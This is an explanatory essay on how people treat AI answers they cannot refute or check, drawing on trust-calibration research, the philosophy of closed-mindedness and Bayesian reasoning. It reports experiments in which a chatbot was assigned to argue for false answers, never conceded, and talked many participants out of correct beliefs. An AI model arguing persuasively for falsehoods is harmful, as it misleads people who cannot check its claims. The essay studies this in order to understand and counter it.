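# How people respond to AI claims they cannot refute or check

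## A claim you cannot check from a source that seems to know

People increasingly ask AI systems questions they cannot answer themselves, about medicine, law, physics or the future. The system gives an answer and reasons for it, and quite often the person can neither find a flaw in the reasons nor check the answer. Such an answer is an unrefuted claim, whether it is true or false. Psychologists, philosophers and computer scientists have studied what people do with unrefuted claims, what they have good reason to do, and how closely their trust follows the system's accuracy.

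Suppose somebody sitting in a canoe in a swimming pool drops a rock from the canoe into the water, and a woman is asked whether the pool's water level goes up or down. She is 90% sure that it goes down. She asks a chatbot, which says that it goes up because the rock is now submerged and pushes water aside. She objects that the canoe floats higher without the rock. The chatbot replies that the canoe rises only a little, while the whole rock is now under water. Each step sounds right to her, and she has no answer key to check the conclusion against.

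She was right that the water level falls. In the canoe, the rock displaces its own weight in water. On the bottom it displaces only its own volume, which is less water because rock is denser. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, used this question and 29 others in experiments where a language model argued for whichever answer the researchers assigned to it. Only 19% of the students who tried the canoe question in a preliminary test got it right. From the conversations in which the model and participant disagreed, the researchers estimate that someone who is right and 90% sure still switches to the false answer about 60% of the time. That estimate comes from a fitted curve, and participants earned no money for being right.

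Sticking to answers they felt sure of would not have served participants well either, because 45% of the answers they gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong. The researchers deliberately chose questions that people tend to get wrong, so we can learn little from this figure about how far people should trust themselves on familiar topics.

### Three situations that are easy to confuse

The woman with the canoe cannot find the flaw in the claim, has no answer key to check it against, and is dealing with a source that seems to know more physics than she does. These three conditions often occur together, but each can occur alone.

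Someone who finds no flaw in an argument may have missed one, so the conclusion could still be false. Finding a flaw wouldn't settle the question either, because a flawed argument can have a true conclusion. Jones and colleagues ran conversations about whether the Earth, shrunk to the size of a billiard ball, would be smoother or rougher than one. In several of them, OpenAI's GPT-5 argued for the correct answer but gave Mount Everest nearly four times its proper height, so a participant who rejected the conclusion because of that error would have been wrong.

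Being unable to check an answer is a different problem from being unable to find the flaw in an argument. She could settle the canoe question in five minutes with a stone, a floating bowl and a kitchen sink, without ever finding the bad step. No such test exists for why a war began or whether a career change was wise. On those questions, she might spot an obvious flaw in an argument and still have no way to establish the answer.

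A source's apparent expertise can also persuade people without any argument. In one experiment, Jones and colleagues took the question each participant had answered correctly with the most confidence (95% on average) and showed some of them a single line, headed "The LLM Assistant says", that named the wrong answer and gave no reasons. Of those participants, 17% switched, where the researchers would have expected about 3% by chance. Philosophers speak of epistemic dependence when a person has to rely on another's word because she cannot assess the evidence herself. Whether this is reasonable depends on whether the source really is expert on the question, not on how the argument sounds.

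### Adopt, reject, suspend judgment or look for an indirect check

*Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (Benk and Sokol, 2026) describes a hiker at a fork in heavy fog, with a storm approaching and a machine that recommends the left path. The hiker could deal with the uncertainty by following the machine, waiting for the fog to clear, turning back, or asking someone more experienced. In the story, the recommendation is correct because the left path is shorter, but the hiker slips on it and suffers a head injury. The outcome is therefore a poor test of whether following the advice was sensible.

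Adopting a false answer is a mistake, but the woman cannot tell that the answer is false. She can avoid adopting answers from a source that does no better than she does on this kind of question, or from one built to steer her. She can also avoid what the researchers Shaw and Nave call cognitive surrender, which is adopting an AI's answer with little scrutiny instead of reasoning for oneself.

Rejecting a source's answer is a mistake when the source is more accurate than the person and she keeps her own view because it is hers. Some people reject such answers as a matter of policy. The blogger Scott Alexander coined the term "epistemic learned helplessness" for refusing to be persuaded by arguments in fields where you know you can't tell good arguments from bad ones. This policy protects people from clever nonsense but also makes them reject surprising truths.

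Suspending judgment is safe in the canoe example because the answer has no practical consequences. But a hiker who waits in the fog may be caught there by the storm, and a patient who can't decide about an operation goes without it in the meantime. Suspending judgment is also a mistake when someone has good enough evidence for a conclusion but abandons it because of one objection they can't answer.

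When a claim itself cannot be checked, an indirect check uses evidence about the source or the process, such as a track record, the incentives of whoever built the system, an independent review, or a computer-verified proof. This takes time, and for small questions it can be more trouble than the error would be. It also misleads when the second source shares the faults of the first. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) reports on quiz teams that could consult two AI systems. AI advice misled teams that began with a correct answer 1.7% of the time, but more than 10% of the time when both systems gave the same wrong answer. Teams that began with a wrong answer passed over correct AI advice 64.5% of the time if one system agreed with them.

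### Trust, reliance and calibration

Trust is an attitude, the belief that a source will be right or helpful. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) defines it as a willingness to be vulnerable to the other party. Reliance is behaviour, acting on or adopting what the source provides, whether or not one claims to trust it. The two diverged in a study by Jones and colleagues, whose participants watched an assistant argue for the wrong answer four times in a row and learned the right answer each time. Asked afterwards how likely they would be to follow its advice in a real situation, they gave it 2.5 out of 7. Yet on the fifth question, which they had felt unsure about, 61% had switched to its answer. People also sometimes have to use a system they do not trust. Many experiments nonetheless use reliance as a proxy for trust, as Henrique and Santos (2025) point out, and do themselves, in *Dynamic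 Trust Calibration Using Contextual Bandits*.

Calibration is the match between trust or confidence and actual accuracy. *From Process to Evidence* (2026), which concerns lawyers' use of AI, quotes the standard definition from research on automation, "the correspondence between a person's trust in the automation and the automation's capabilities". In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) insist that more trust is not better in itself, and they distinguish trust, a state of the user, from trustworthiness, a property of the system. If a machine is right six times in ten, someone who expects six has better calibrated trust than someone who expects nine.

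For any single answer, the machine is right or wrong and the person follows it or does not:

| | The person follows the machine | The person does not follow it |
|---|---|---|
| The machine is right | Correct reliance | Under-reliance |
| The machine is wrong | Over-reliance | Correct self-reliance |

A high rate of following does not show which of these cells a person's decisions fall into. If a machine gets 80 of 100 questions right, two people could each follow it 80 times with very different results. Anna follows it on exactly the 80 it gets right. Ben follows it on 64 of those and on 16 of the 20 it gets wrong. Anna makes no errors of reliance, while Ben makes 16 errors of over-reliance and 16 of under-reliance. He would have done as well, on average, by following it on 80 questions chosen at random. To tell the two apart, a researcher needs to know how often each person accepts correct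 output and how often each catches incorrect output, the two rates that *From Process to Evidence* names. Anna scores 100% on both, while Ben scores 80% on the first and 20% on the second.

Even the four-cell table omits what the person thought before seeing the advice. Someone who already agreed with the machine is counted as following it, although the advice changed nothing. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies that tried to measure whether reliance was appropriate. Ten of them addressed this problem by recording people's answers before and after the advice, then looking at cases where the person and the machine initially disagreed. Eight studies reported how often people agreed with the machine, and eight reported how often they switched, but neither rate measures whether agreeing or switching was wise.

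People can under-rely on AI as often as they over-rely on it, though public discussion dwells on over-reliance. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, quiz teams missed 3.9% of their chances to take correct advice, and AI misled them on 1.7% of the answers they initially had right. These percentages have different bases, so they do not show that one error was twice as frequent as the other.

All of these measurements need somebody who knows the right answer. In an experiment the researcher knows it, and may or may not share it. Ground-truth feedback means telling people the correct answer after they have decided, so they can see how accurate the adviser was. Jones and colleagues give several reasons why this feedback is scarce outside the laboratory. People mostly consult chatbots about things they do not know, so they are unlikely to notice errors. The results of financial or dietary advice take time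 to appear. A job application can fail for many reasons other than bad advice, and some historical and political questions are never settled. Benk and Sokol add that where no one could know the right answer, asking whether trust is well calibrated may have no definite meaning. Moral and personal advice often falls into this category. Most experiments on unrefuted claims are limited to claims that the experimenter can check but the participants cannot.

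### From human advisers to machines that argue

Research on taking advice predates chatbots and usually uses the judge-adviser design, in which a person (the judge) answers a question, receives advice and answers again. When the answers are numbers, researchers calculate the weight on advice, which is the distance the judge moved divided by the distance between the first answer and the advice. For example, a judge who guesses from a photograph that a man weighs 143 pounds, hears 163 and settles on 149 has moved 6 of the 20 pounds, so the weight on advice is 30%. People usually give other people's advice too little weight. They move 30 to 35% of the way toward it on average, according to *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019), although with one randomly chosen adviser they would generally do best to go halfway.

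Judges in some of these studies could also tell good advisers from bad without learning the right answers. Jones and colleagues describe work from 2000 by Yaniv and Kleinberger in which advisers gave a year and a range for a historical event. A judge could recognize a bad adviser by an obviously wrong date, such as 1450 for the US constitution.

Early studies of advice from machines seemed to conflict. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) asked people to forecast outcomes such as how well business students would do, and then to bet a bonus on either a statistical model or a human forecaster, usually themselves. The model forecast more accurately in all five studies. Yet participants who had first seen it make 10 or 15 forecasts, along with the true outcomes, were less likely to bet on it than those who had not, even when they had seen it beat the human. Seeing a human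 make mistakes put people off the human less. The researchers called this pattern algorithm aversion.

Four years later, Logg and colleagues reported the opposite tendency and named it algorithm appreciation. They gave everyone the same advice, 163 pounds for a man who weighed 164, and changed only its stated source. Participants gave the advice 45% weight when they thought it came from an algorithm and 30% when they thought it came from other people. The pattern held for forecasts of song rankings and of romantic attraction, where 119 academic researchers had predicted aversion to algorithms. Experienced professional forecasters gave algorithmic advice less weight than lay people did, which made them less accurate.

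The two findings conflict less than their names suggest. Logg and colleagues note that later authors often cite the 2015 experiments as proof of a general dislike of algorithms, yet participants who had seen no forecasts chose the algorithm more often than the human. The aversion appeared after participants saw the algorithm make mistakes. Any mistakes in an unrefuted claim stay hidden, so the 2019 result looks like the closer precedent. But neither result shows a fixed preference. *In Praise of Computation*, a later study, found people about equally divided when choosing between a human and an algorithm across a range of settings.

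Most of the AI advisers in this literature gave very brief advice. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes a surge of studies around 2020, typically with systems that output a single label, which a person could accept or reject. Unlike these systems, a chatbot gives reasons for its answer, and the person may be unable to refute them. When Jones and colleagues replaced the one-line message with a conversation, the share of people who gave up their most confident correct answer rose from 17% to 42%. Reasons may account for only part of that increase, since a conversation also brings flattery, rapport and more time on the question.

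A chatbot also answers objections. Raising an objection used to be a fair test of an adviser, because someone defending a bad answer would sometimes run out of replies. Jones and colleagues compared human advisers with GPT-5, both told to hold an assigned position. The humans gave way in 6.4% of conversations and GPT-5 in none of 702.

The range of subjects has changed as well. The 2015 forecasting model did one job, and 15 forecasts with their outcomes gave a rough idea of its accuracy. A chatbot takes questions about canoes, leases and chest pain, and its record on one subject is little evidence of how it will do on the others. Automation researchers use the term functional specificity for trust that matches what a system can do on each task, as *From Process to Evidence* explains. To trust a chatbot in this way, a user would have to keep a separate record for each kind of question.

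## Should you lower your confidence when you cannot find the flaw?

The woman with the canoe had no record of the chatbot's accuracy, only an argument she could not fault. Scott Alexander describes a similar experience with books in *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, an essay he first published in 2013 and reposted in 2019. When he was young, he read Immanuel Velikovsky's *Ages in Chaos*, a work of pseudohistory, and found it so convincing that he barely looked for rebuttals. When he did read them, they convinced him just as completely, and he felt foolish for having believed the book. The replies to the rebuttals then convinced him that the book was right after all, and he went back and forth for several more rounds.

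Reading other cranks led him to stop believing Velikovsky. Several were nearly as gifted as Velikovsky and seemed to have overwhelming evidence, but their theories contradicted each other. Noah's Flood can't be a distorted memory of both the fall of Atlantis and a change in the Earth's orbit. All of these arguments had persuaded him, yet some had to be wrong, so he concluded that he was gullible about ancient history and decided to believe the professors of archaeology.

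Failing to answer an argument is a reason to believe its conclusion only if you would probably have answered it had the conclusion been false. Alexander would not have been able to do that in ancient history. He writes that if false arguments sound just as convincing to him as true ones, then how convincing an argument sounds is no evidence either way, and he should keep believing what he believed before. He applies this only to notoriously deceptive arguments in fields he knows little about, and trusts his own reasoning elsewhere. He thinks less educated people should apply it more widely, because otherwise any smooth talker could argue them into anything.

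Alexander thinks this policy has a drawback, because only people who never learn to distrust arguments can discover that something everybody takes for granted is wrong. Those people are also, in his view, more likely to become terrorists or homeopaths. He admires doctors who ignore exciting new studies until a long series of trials and reviews has confirmed them. Their patients avoid many bad treatments but get some good ones years late.

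Alexander also overstates his case when he says he would refuse to admit even the slightest possibility that someone with a clever theory of the Bronze Age was right. His reasoning only supports keeping the probability he started with, which may be tiny but isn't zero.

### Fantl's case for a closed mind

John Stuart Mill wrote that someone who cannot refute the reasons on the other side has no ground for preferring either opinion and should suspend judgment. Most people have some sympathy with this when they are the ones arguing, because it is infuriating to hear that every step of your argument seems right but the other person still isn't persuaded.

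The philosopher Jeremy Fantl, in *The Limitations of the Open Mind* (2018), argues that you are sometimes entitled to stay confident in a belief even when you can't find the flaw in an argument against it. He begins with undisputed cases. Most people who hear the ancient Greek philosopher Zeno's arguments that nothing moves can't say where they go wrong, but they still know that things move. A trick proof that 1 equals 0 doesn't make anyone doubt arithmetic. A murderer who learns that somebody else's fingerprints are on the weapon may have no idea how they got there, but he still knows who did it.

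Fantl calls an argument "apparently flawless" when a person has spent a reasonable time on it, finds every step compelling and can't expose a flaw. He thinks knowledge can survive such arguments on controversial subjects too, including vaccines, evolution and the Holocaust. Clever people have a motive to build a case against any controversial truth, and they will often use methods that a layperson can't assess. A layperson should therefore expect that there is an argument somewhere that would stump her. If she knows something despite expecting this, she learns little from meeting the argument that she hadn't already allowed for. Fantl compares her to Sam in *The Lord of the Rings*, who looks into a magic mirror, sees his home being wrecked and wants to turn back. Galadriel reminds him that he knew such things might be happening when he decided to go on.

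Fantl calls an argument misleading if its conclusion is false. Anyone who knows that the conclusion is false therefore knows that the argument is misleading, even if she has no idea what is wrong with it. Fantl also holds that people should act on what they know. For example, someone who knows that a glass contains petrol should not drink from it. In normal circumstances, he argues, the fact that an argument is misleading is a decisive reason not to let it reduce your confidence. He therefore concludes that there are arguments toward which a person should not be open-minded.

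"Open-minded" is used narrowly here to mean willing to lower your confidence if you study an argument, find the steps compelling and can't locate a flaw. A scholar could spend her whole career on Zeno's paradoxes and still be closed-minded in this sense if she never considers concluding that nothing moves. Fantl adds the proviso that if a person only just knows something, even a weak argument against it may destroy her knowledge.

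Fantl also argues that it is often better not to engage with such arguments, because a closed-minded person must either hide her attitude, which is insincere, or reveal it, which puts the other person on the defensive. McCormick (2024), in *Comments on Jeremy Fantl's The Limitations of the Open Mind*, agrees that people rarely have a duty to engage open-mindedly with claims they know to be false, but she defends talking to the people who make them. If a friend lost his job, spent months online and started repeating QAnon conspiracy theories, she would try to understand what drew him in, which she can do without becoming less sure that he is wrong. She doesn't think that keeping quiet about her certainty deceives him.

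### The dogmatism paradox

Fantl's argument is close to a well-known paradox that Gilbert Harman published in 1973 and credited to Saul Kripke. Suppose you know that Tom stole a book. Any evidence that he didn't is misleading, because it supports something false. You should disregard misleading evidence, so you can disregard any evidence in Tom's favour that ever turns up. Each step seems fine, but reasoning this way seems likely to get innocent people convicted.

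Harman's solution is that new evidence can destroy knowledge. If a reliable witness says that Tom was abroad that week, you may no longer know that he stole the book. In that case, you also no longer know that the witness's evidence is misleading, so you can't disregard it on that ground.

Fantl accepts both Harman's solution and the dogmatic conclusion. They are compatible because they apply at different times. Suppose you know that George Washington was the first US president. If many respected historians announced that this was a hoax, you would stop knowing it and should become less confident. Until then, you know that any such announcement would be false, and Fantl thinks you should be unwilling to let one change your mind. Otherwise, you should be ready to let an argument persuade you even when you know it is misleading. Fantl finds this absurd because it would mean thinking, "It's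 misleading and I'd better check whether it's misleading."

He also thinks that Harman's solution applies less often than people assume. Evidence that clears Tom is surprising, and surprising evidence can destroy knowledge. A clever argument against a controversial belief is not very surprising, so a person can often hear it and still know what she knew before.

This position has an awkward consequence. If you should be unwilling to let the historians change your mind, you might as well switch off the television before they speak, and then you never lose your knowledge. Fantl accepts such results. He considers someone who has excellent evidence for a false belief. By his principle, she will ignore the one argument that could have corrected her, and he says she will be right to do so.

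A more practical worry is that people will misuse the principle. A man who wrongly thinks he knows that the climate isn't warming will use it to dismiss climate scientists. Fantl answers that people can misapply any rule of this form. You shouldn't shoot if the gun is loaded, and that remains true even though people sometimes make mistakes about whether guns are loaded. This is a good defence of the principle's truth, but you can check whether a gun is loaded by opening it, and someone who wonders whether she knows a thing or merely feels sure of it has no similar check. Fantl says he is not offering advice at this point, only stating when closed-mindedness is proper.

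### Why experts should often change their minds more

Fantl claims that when an amateur and an expert both fail to find the flaw in an argument, the amateur often has less reason to change her mind. The expert would probably have noticed an obvious flaw, so her failure to find one is some evidence for the argument. The amateur's failure is weaker evidence because she can say that she wouldn't have noticed the flaw even if there were one.

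This makes ignorance an advantage, but a small one. Fantl points out that experts come across far fewer misleading arguments that they can't fault, and that amateurs may find it harder to gain knowledge of a controversial subject. An amateur may also understand every premise of an argument but not know what the arguer left out. For example, someone who defends a controversial honorary degree can list the recipient's good works, and all of them may be real, but to judge the case you would need to know what else the recipient has said and done.

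Fantl argues that an amateur can set aside an opponent's argument because she is a poor judge of such things, yet keep her own belief, only if that belief rests on a kind of evidence she can handle. Otherwise she should set aside her own reasons too. Fantl's proposed test for whether she can handle a kind of evidence is whether it could give her knowledge by itself. Most people can't evaluate climate data, but they can evaluate the agreement among climate scientists, which may give them reason to trust the scientists without judging the argument. A contrarian's technical paper then doesn't undermine their belief. A man who rejects the consensus because of his own amateur reading of temperature charts can't use this defense, since he is no better at judging his own evidence than his opponent's.

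He illustrates the condition with an imaginary animal. You believe that no mammal has 37 legs because nobody has ever seen one, but then you see one. You can't dismiss the sighting by saying that you are bad at judging what you see, because your belief relied on people's eyesight too.

Meeting the condition still doesn't guarantee that you keep your knowledge. Fantl describes a worker whose surgeon tells her that she has broken a bone in her wrist. Later, alone in the company doctor's office, she sees her X-ray with a note reading "No visible fracture", and she can't see a fracture either. She clearly no longer knows that the bone is broken. Yet the reasoning so far implies that she should ignore the X-ray, because she has no skill with X-rays and her original belief rests on a surgeon's word, which she is competent to judge. Fantl agrees that she has lost her knowledge, and explains that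 an X-ray with no visible fracture is surprising if the bone is broken. If she had been certain in advance that the company doctor would come up with something persuasive whatever the state of her wrist, she could have kept her belief. Being an amateur is therefore most useful against arguments you expected to meet whether or not your belief was true.

### What "I found no flaw" is worth

Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating a probability when new evidence comes in, shows how large these effects are. For a listener who has studied an argument and found nothing wrong with it, the rule is

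P(true | no flaw found) = P(no flaw found | true) × P(true) / P(no flaw found)

where the vertical bar means "given that". P(true) is the prior, the probability she gave the claim before she heard the argument.

Suppose there are 2,000 surprising claims, each with an argument behind it, and 5% of the claims are true. That makes 100 true claims and 1,900 false ones. Suppose also that the argument for a true claim looks flawless 95% of the time, to novices and experts alike. They differ in how often a false claim's argument fools them, which is 85% of the time for the novice and 10% for the expert. (These numbers are invented.)

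The novice finds no flaw in the arguments for 95 of the true claims and 1,615 of the false ones, so 95 of these 1,710 claims, or 5.6%, are true. The expert finds no flaw in the arguments for 95 true claims and 190 false ones, so 95 of 285, or 33%, are true. Both started at 5%, but after failing to find a flaw, the expert should take the claim quite seriously, while the novice's confidence should barely change.

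An argument that looks flawless to you should change your confidence only as much as the ratio of how often arguments for true claims look flawless to you to how often arguments for false claims do. This ratio is 95 to 10, or 9.5, for the expert and 95 to 85, or about 1.1, for the novice. Alexander's description of himself corresponds to a ratio of exactly 1, so the argument should not change his confidence.

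The prior matters just as much:

| Probability before hearing the argument | Novice who finds no flaw | Expert who finds no flaw |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.1% | 8.8% |
| 5% | 5.6% | 33% |
| 20% | 22% | 70% |
| 50% | 53% | 90% |
| 80% | 82% | 97% |

A novice who is a bad judge of arguments should leave the conversation with roughly the opinion she brought to it. Her poor judgment doesn't justify dismissing the claim as nonsense, so if she thought beforehand that it had an even chance of being true, she should still think it has about an even chance.

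The table also shows why experts don't have to believe everything they can't refute. An expert who started at 5% should still think the claim is probably false. This helps explain why people can reject trick proofs that 1 equals 0, a case that Fantl admits his point about amateurs doesn't cover. These proofs use school algebra, which plenty of people are good at, and even a great mathematician might fail to spot the error in a new one. She can still reject the conclusion, because the probability that 1 equals 0 is so close to zero that multiplying it by 9.5 makes no practical difference.

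Fantl does the same calculation with the probability that the argument is misleading. In this example that probability falls from 95% to 94.4% for the novice and to 66.7% for the expert. If knowledge required a probability of 94%, the novice would still know that the claim was false and the expert would not. Fantl doesn't commit himself to any particular threshold for knowledge, and a person who reasons with probabilities doesn't need one to work out how confident to be.

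Finding a flaw is also weaker evidence than it feels. The novice thinks she sees a flaw in the arguments for 5 of the true claims and 285 of the false ones, so a claim whose argument looks flawed to her still has a 1.7% chance of being true. Fantl notes that people tend to find flaws in arguments against what they already believe, whether or not the flaws are there. If someone does this equally often with good and bad arguments, finding a flaw gives her no evidence about whether an argument is good.

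With the novice's numbers, the woman with the canoe had reason to keep her answer. Her 90% confidence left 10% for the chatbot's answer, and an argument she couldn't fault should have raised this only to 11%. But in the experiments by Jones and colleagues, answers given with at least 90% confidence were wrong 45% of the time. If she had known this, she should have started by giving the chatbot's answer about 45% and ended at 48%. In both cases the argument should barely change her confidence, so how much she should believe the chatbot depends almost entirely on whether her original confidence was justified.

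### Ballantyne's objections

The philosopher Nathan Ballantyne doubts that being an amateur excuses someone from lowering her confidence when she cannot find the flaw. He imagines an amateur thinking about her own situation. If she had studied the subject for years and still found no flaw, she would have to change her mind at least a little. She would be excused only because she never did the work. It seems that this shouldn't protect her opinion, and that she should do what an expert would do in her place.

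Fantl replies that someone who cannot find the flaw could just as well reason that there is one. The argument would look good to her whatever its quality, and she still knows that the conclusion is false, so presumably an expert could find the mistake.

The invented numbers suggest that Fantl is right about this. Suppose that whenever the expert finds no flaw in an argument, the novice finds none either. Of the 1,710 arguments in which the novice finds no flaw, the expert would also find none in 285, or one-sixth. The expert would find the flaw in the other five-sixths, and those claims are all false. The novice doesn't know which group her argument belongs to, so she should average the 33% confidence appropriate to the first group and the 0% appropriate to the second, weighted by their sizes. The result is 5.6%, the same as before. Ballantyne's amateur considers only the arguments in which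 the expert finds no flaw.

Fantl concedes that an amateur may lose her knowledge if she learns that an expert really did fail to find the flaw. In the example, she should then go to 33% along with the expert, even if she doesn't understand the argument at all. Her inability to judge the argument no longer excuses her from changing her confidence, because she is now relying on a fact about the expert.

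Ballantyne's other objection concerns where the amateur's confidence comes from. Fantl allows it to come from a feeling that something is obvious. He thinks, for example, that a person who finds it obvious that nobody has psychic powers can know this even if she can't find a flaw in the statistical studies that seem to show otherwise. Ballantyne responds that such a feeling is reliable only if it developed from a representative sample of the evidence, and that an amateur hasn't seen such a sample, so she is lucky if she turns out to be right.

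Fantl replies that people do know some things because they are obvious. Nobody has to study moral philosophy, for example, to know that an atrocity is wrong. Fantl adds that amateurs also have plenty of support for their beliefs beyond a feeling, such as their knowledge that the Earth goes around the Sun and that chlorophyll makes plants green.

To anyone standing on the ground, it seems obvious that the Sun is what moves. Laypeople know better because astronomers worked it out and teachers passed it on. The Sun example therefore supports the idea that amateurs can know things through other people, but it is a rather poor reason to trust what feels obvious. Ballantyne objects to the prior rather than the calculation. If an amateur's 5% is only a feeling about a subject she has never studied, she may not be entitled to it.

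Fantl's book also discusses an earlier example from Ballantyne. Fifteen years ago you formed careful views about government spending and economic growth, and then you got busy with work and family. An online search now finds thousands of results you haven't read, some of which clearly challenge your position. Ballantyne thinks that beliefs about controversial matters rarely stay rational after a discovery like this. Fantl is more optimistic, and points out that people still know the Holocaust happened despite a vast denial literature they will never read. Both seem right about their own example, since you would expect some real discoveries from fifteen years of economics but not from Holocaust denial.

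### When resistance becomes stubbornness

Some people who say "I can't answer that, but I don't believe it" are reasoning well, and others are being stubborn. An outsider often can't tell which from a single conversation, because the difference shows in how they treat other arguments.

A stubborn person appeals to her inability to judge arguments only when it suits her. She accepts statistics that favour her side, but when they go against her she says you can prove anything with statistics. If she finds false arguments of some kind convincing 85% of the time, though, she does so whichever side they support. She should therefore give the arguments of that kind that formed her beliefs almost as little weight as she gives the ones that now challenge them. Anyone who applies Alexander's policy honestly will probably have to become less confident in some of what she already believes.

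It is also stubborn to claim you can't judge an argument about something you understand. A plumber who can't find a flaw in an argument about water pressure belongs in the expert's column of the table. If he stays at 5% when he should be at 33%, he is ignoring good evidence.

More arguments increase the difference between novice and expert. If the arguments were independent, two that looked flawless would take the expert from 5% to 83%, while the novice would need 27 to get past 50%. In practice even 27 might not be enough, because the gap in her knowledge that hides the flaw in one bad argument will probably hide the flaws in the rest, as with Alexander's shelf of pseudohistory. A novice who isn't moved by the tenth clever argument from the same source isn't necessarily being stubborn.

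A novice can also become harder to fool. Fantl suggests that presenting the best case against one's own position trains readers to judge the kind of evidence the writer is using, and that this is a neglected reason for writers to do it. Suppose the novice reads enough good objections on both sides that false arguments fool her 40% of the time instead of 85%. If she then finds no flaw in the argument for a claim she had considered 5% likely, she should raise her confidence to 11%.

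## When a layperson has reason to defer to a machine

If an argument you can't judge should barely change your mind, you need some other reason to believe people who know more than you do. The philosopher John Hardwig, in *Epistemic Dependence* (1985), lists things he believes without having the evidence for them, such as that smoking causes lung cancer and that his car stalls because the carburetor needs rebuilding. He could probably never understand some of this evidence. He tried hard to learn first-year calculus and failed, and relativity theory requires much more mathematics. He still thinks his belief in relativity is rational, because he has good reasons to believe that physicists have good reasons to believe it.

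Scientists depend on each other in the same way. Hardwig describes a particle physics paper with 99 authors, many of whom wouldn't have known how their colleagues arrived at a given number in it. He concludes that it is sometimes irrational to think for yourself. A layperson can raise objections but has to rely on the expert to judge them, and she may have to accept that an objection fails even though it still seems good to her.

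Hardwig makes exceptions to deference for experts who are lying, have a stake in the answer or are giving in to pressure from colleagues. Suspicions of this kind matter more to a layperson than to another expert, who can test the argument itself. If the best experts disagree, he thinks the layperson should suspend judgment or admit that her choice has no rational basis.

Hardwig also claims that a layperson's reasons for trusting an expert are not evidence for what the expert says. Almassi disputes this in *Experts, Evidence, and Epistemic Independence*, and Bayes' theorem supports this objection. If experts are more likely to believe a claim when it is true than when it is false, then you should become more confident in the claim when you learn that an expert believes it.

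If the woman with the canoe had taken the chatbot for an expert, Hardwig's advice would have led her to drop a good objection. She first needs a way to tell whether the chatbot is an expert, and Hardwig mainly suggests asking other experts.

### The novice and the two experts

In *Experts* (2001), Alvin Goldman asks how a novice can work out which of two people is more credible when both claim to be experts and they disagree. He calls this the novice/2-expert problem. The novice has no opinions on the subject that she trusts enough to decide between them, and no time to become an expert herself. A juror who hears two conflicting eyewitnesses is in a similar position. He didn't see the crime, but he can find out whether each witness was really there and how good their eyesight is.

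Goldman suggests five sources of evidence about experts: the arguments they offer, the agreement of other experts, appraisals by people qualified to judge them (including credentials), their interests and biases, and their track records. All five are also relevant to deciding how far to trust a single adviser, which is the more common situation for someone asking a chatbot.

Arguments are of limited help to a novice because much of an expert's case consists of what Goldman calls esoteric statements, which she lacks the knowledge to check. She may still learn something from how a debate goes. If one expert rebuts everything the other says and the other never rebuts the first, the first probably knows more. Goldman is warier of quick, smooth replies, because skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses can give them too.

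A chatbot can rebut objections and write fluently even when it is defending a false answer. GPT-5 never gave way in the experiments by Jones and colleagues, whichever answer it had to defend, so the fact that it always had a reply was no evidence that the answer was true. *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI* (Karnatak, Van Kleek and Shadbolt, 2026) cites research in which people took fluent and confident writing as a sign of credibility even when it didn't reflect accuracy. This habit is reasonable with human beings, because it takes years to learn to talk fluently about kidney disease, and most people who can do it have studied kidneys. But a language model writes fluently about nearly everything, including subjects on which it is often wrong.

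The novice can still check the parts of an answer that are not esoteric. For example, she can look up the height of Mount Everest and catch GPT-5's mistake in the billiard-ball conversations. An error like this doesn't refute the conclusion, but it is a reason to put less trust in the statements she can't check.

### What a second opinion adds

An obvious way to check an adviser is to ask another. Suppose you start out thinking yes and no are equally likely, and two advisers who each answer yes/no questions correctly 80% of the time both say yes.

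If two advisers are each right on 80% of yes-or-no questions and their errors are independent, then out of 100 questions they will both be right on 64 and both be wrong on 4. They agree on those 68, and are right on 94% of them. If the second adviser merely repeats the first, they agree on all 100 questions and are right on 80, so the second opinion adds nothing.

Goldman derives the general rule from Bayes' theorem. With even odds at the start, the odds that the shared answer is right are

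(chance the first is right / chance the first is wrong) × (chance the second agrees if the first is right / chance the second agrees if the first is wrong)

The first fraction is 80/20, or 4. The second depends on how the second adviser reaches an answer:

| How the second adviser answers | Agrees when the first is right | Agrees when the first is wrong | Chance that the shared answer is right |
|---|---|---|---|
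| Independently | 80% | 20% | 94% |
| Copies half the time, otherwise independently | 90% | 60% | 86% |
| Always copies | 100% | 100% | 80% |

A second adviser adds no evidence if they are equally likely to agree with the first whether the first is right or wrong, even if they agree only 40% of the time. Goldman's examples are a guru with slavish followers and a rumour that reaches you from four people who all heard it from the same source. Counting the advisers on each side can therefore give the wrong answer. If two independent advisers who are each right 80% of the time say yes, and ten others say no but are all repeating one person who is also right 80% of the time, yes is 80% likely.

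In *When experts disagree*, David Coady argues that Goldman's principle about non-independent opinions is not true in general. One reason to agree is that in real life nobody tells you how often an adviser is right. A good doctor who has repeated a colleague's diagnoses for years has probably noticed that the colleague is usually right, so her repeating them is some evidence of the colleague's skill. A follower who would have repeated anyone provides no such evidence.

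Two AI models are probably somewhere in the middle of the table. Their developers train them on much of the same text, so a misconception common in that text can end up in both. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, quiz teams were misled far more often when both of their AI systems gave the same wrong answer. Asking the same chatbot again in a new conversation is an even worse test. It may catch an occasional slip, but not an error the model makes consistently.

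Goldman describes two ways a second opinion can be useful. One is to reach the answer by a separate route, as the woman with the canoe could with a stone and a bowl of water. The other is to look for errors in the first adviser's reasons. If a physicist read the chatbot's explanation and agreed with it, her agreement would add considerable support, because she would probably have noticed any mistake. A second chatbot could also provide this check, but only to the extent that it is more likely to object when the first is wrong than when it is right.

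### Credentials, interests and track records

Goldman treats credentials as another form of agreement among experts. A medical school grants a degree when its teachers are satisfied that the student has mastered the methods and facts they consider fundamental. An AI system's closest equivalent to a degree is a test score, sometimes on the same exams that people take.

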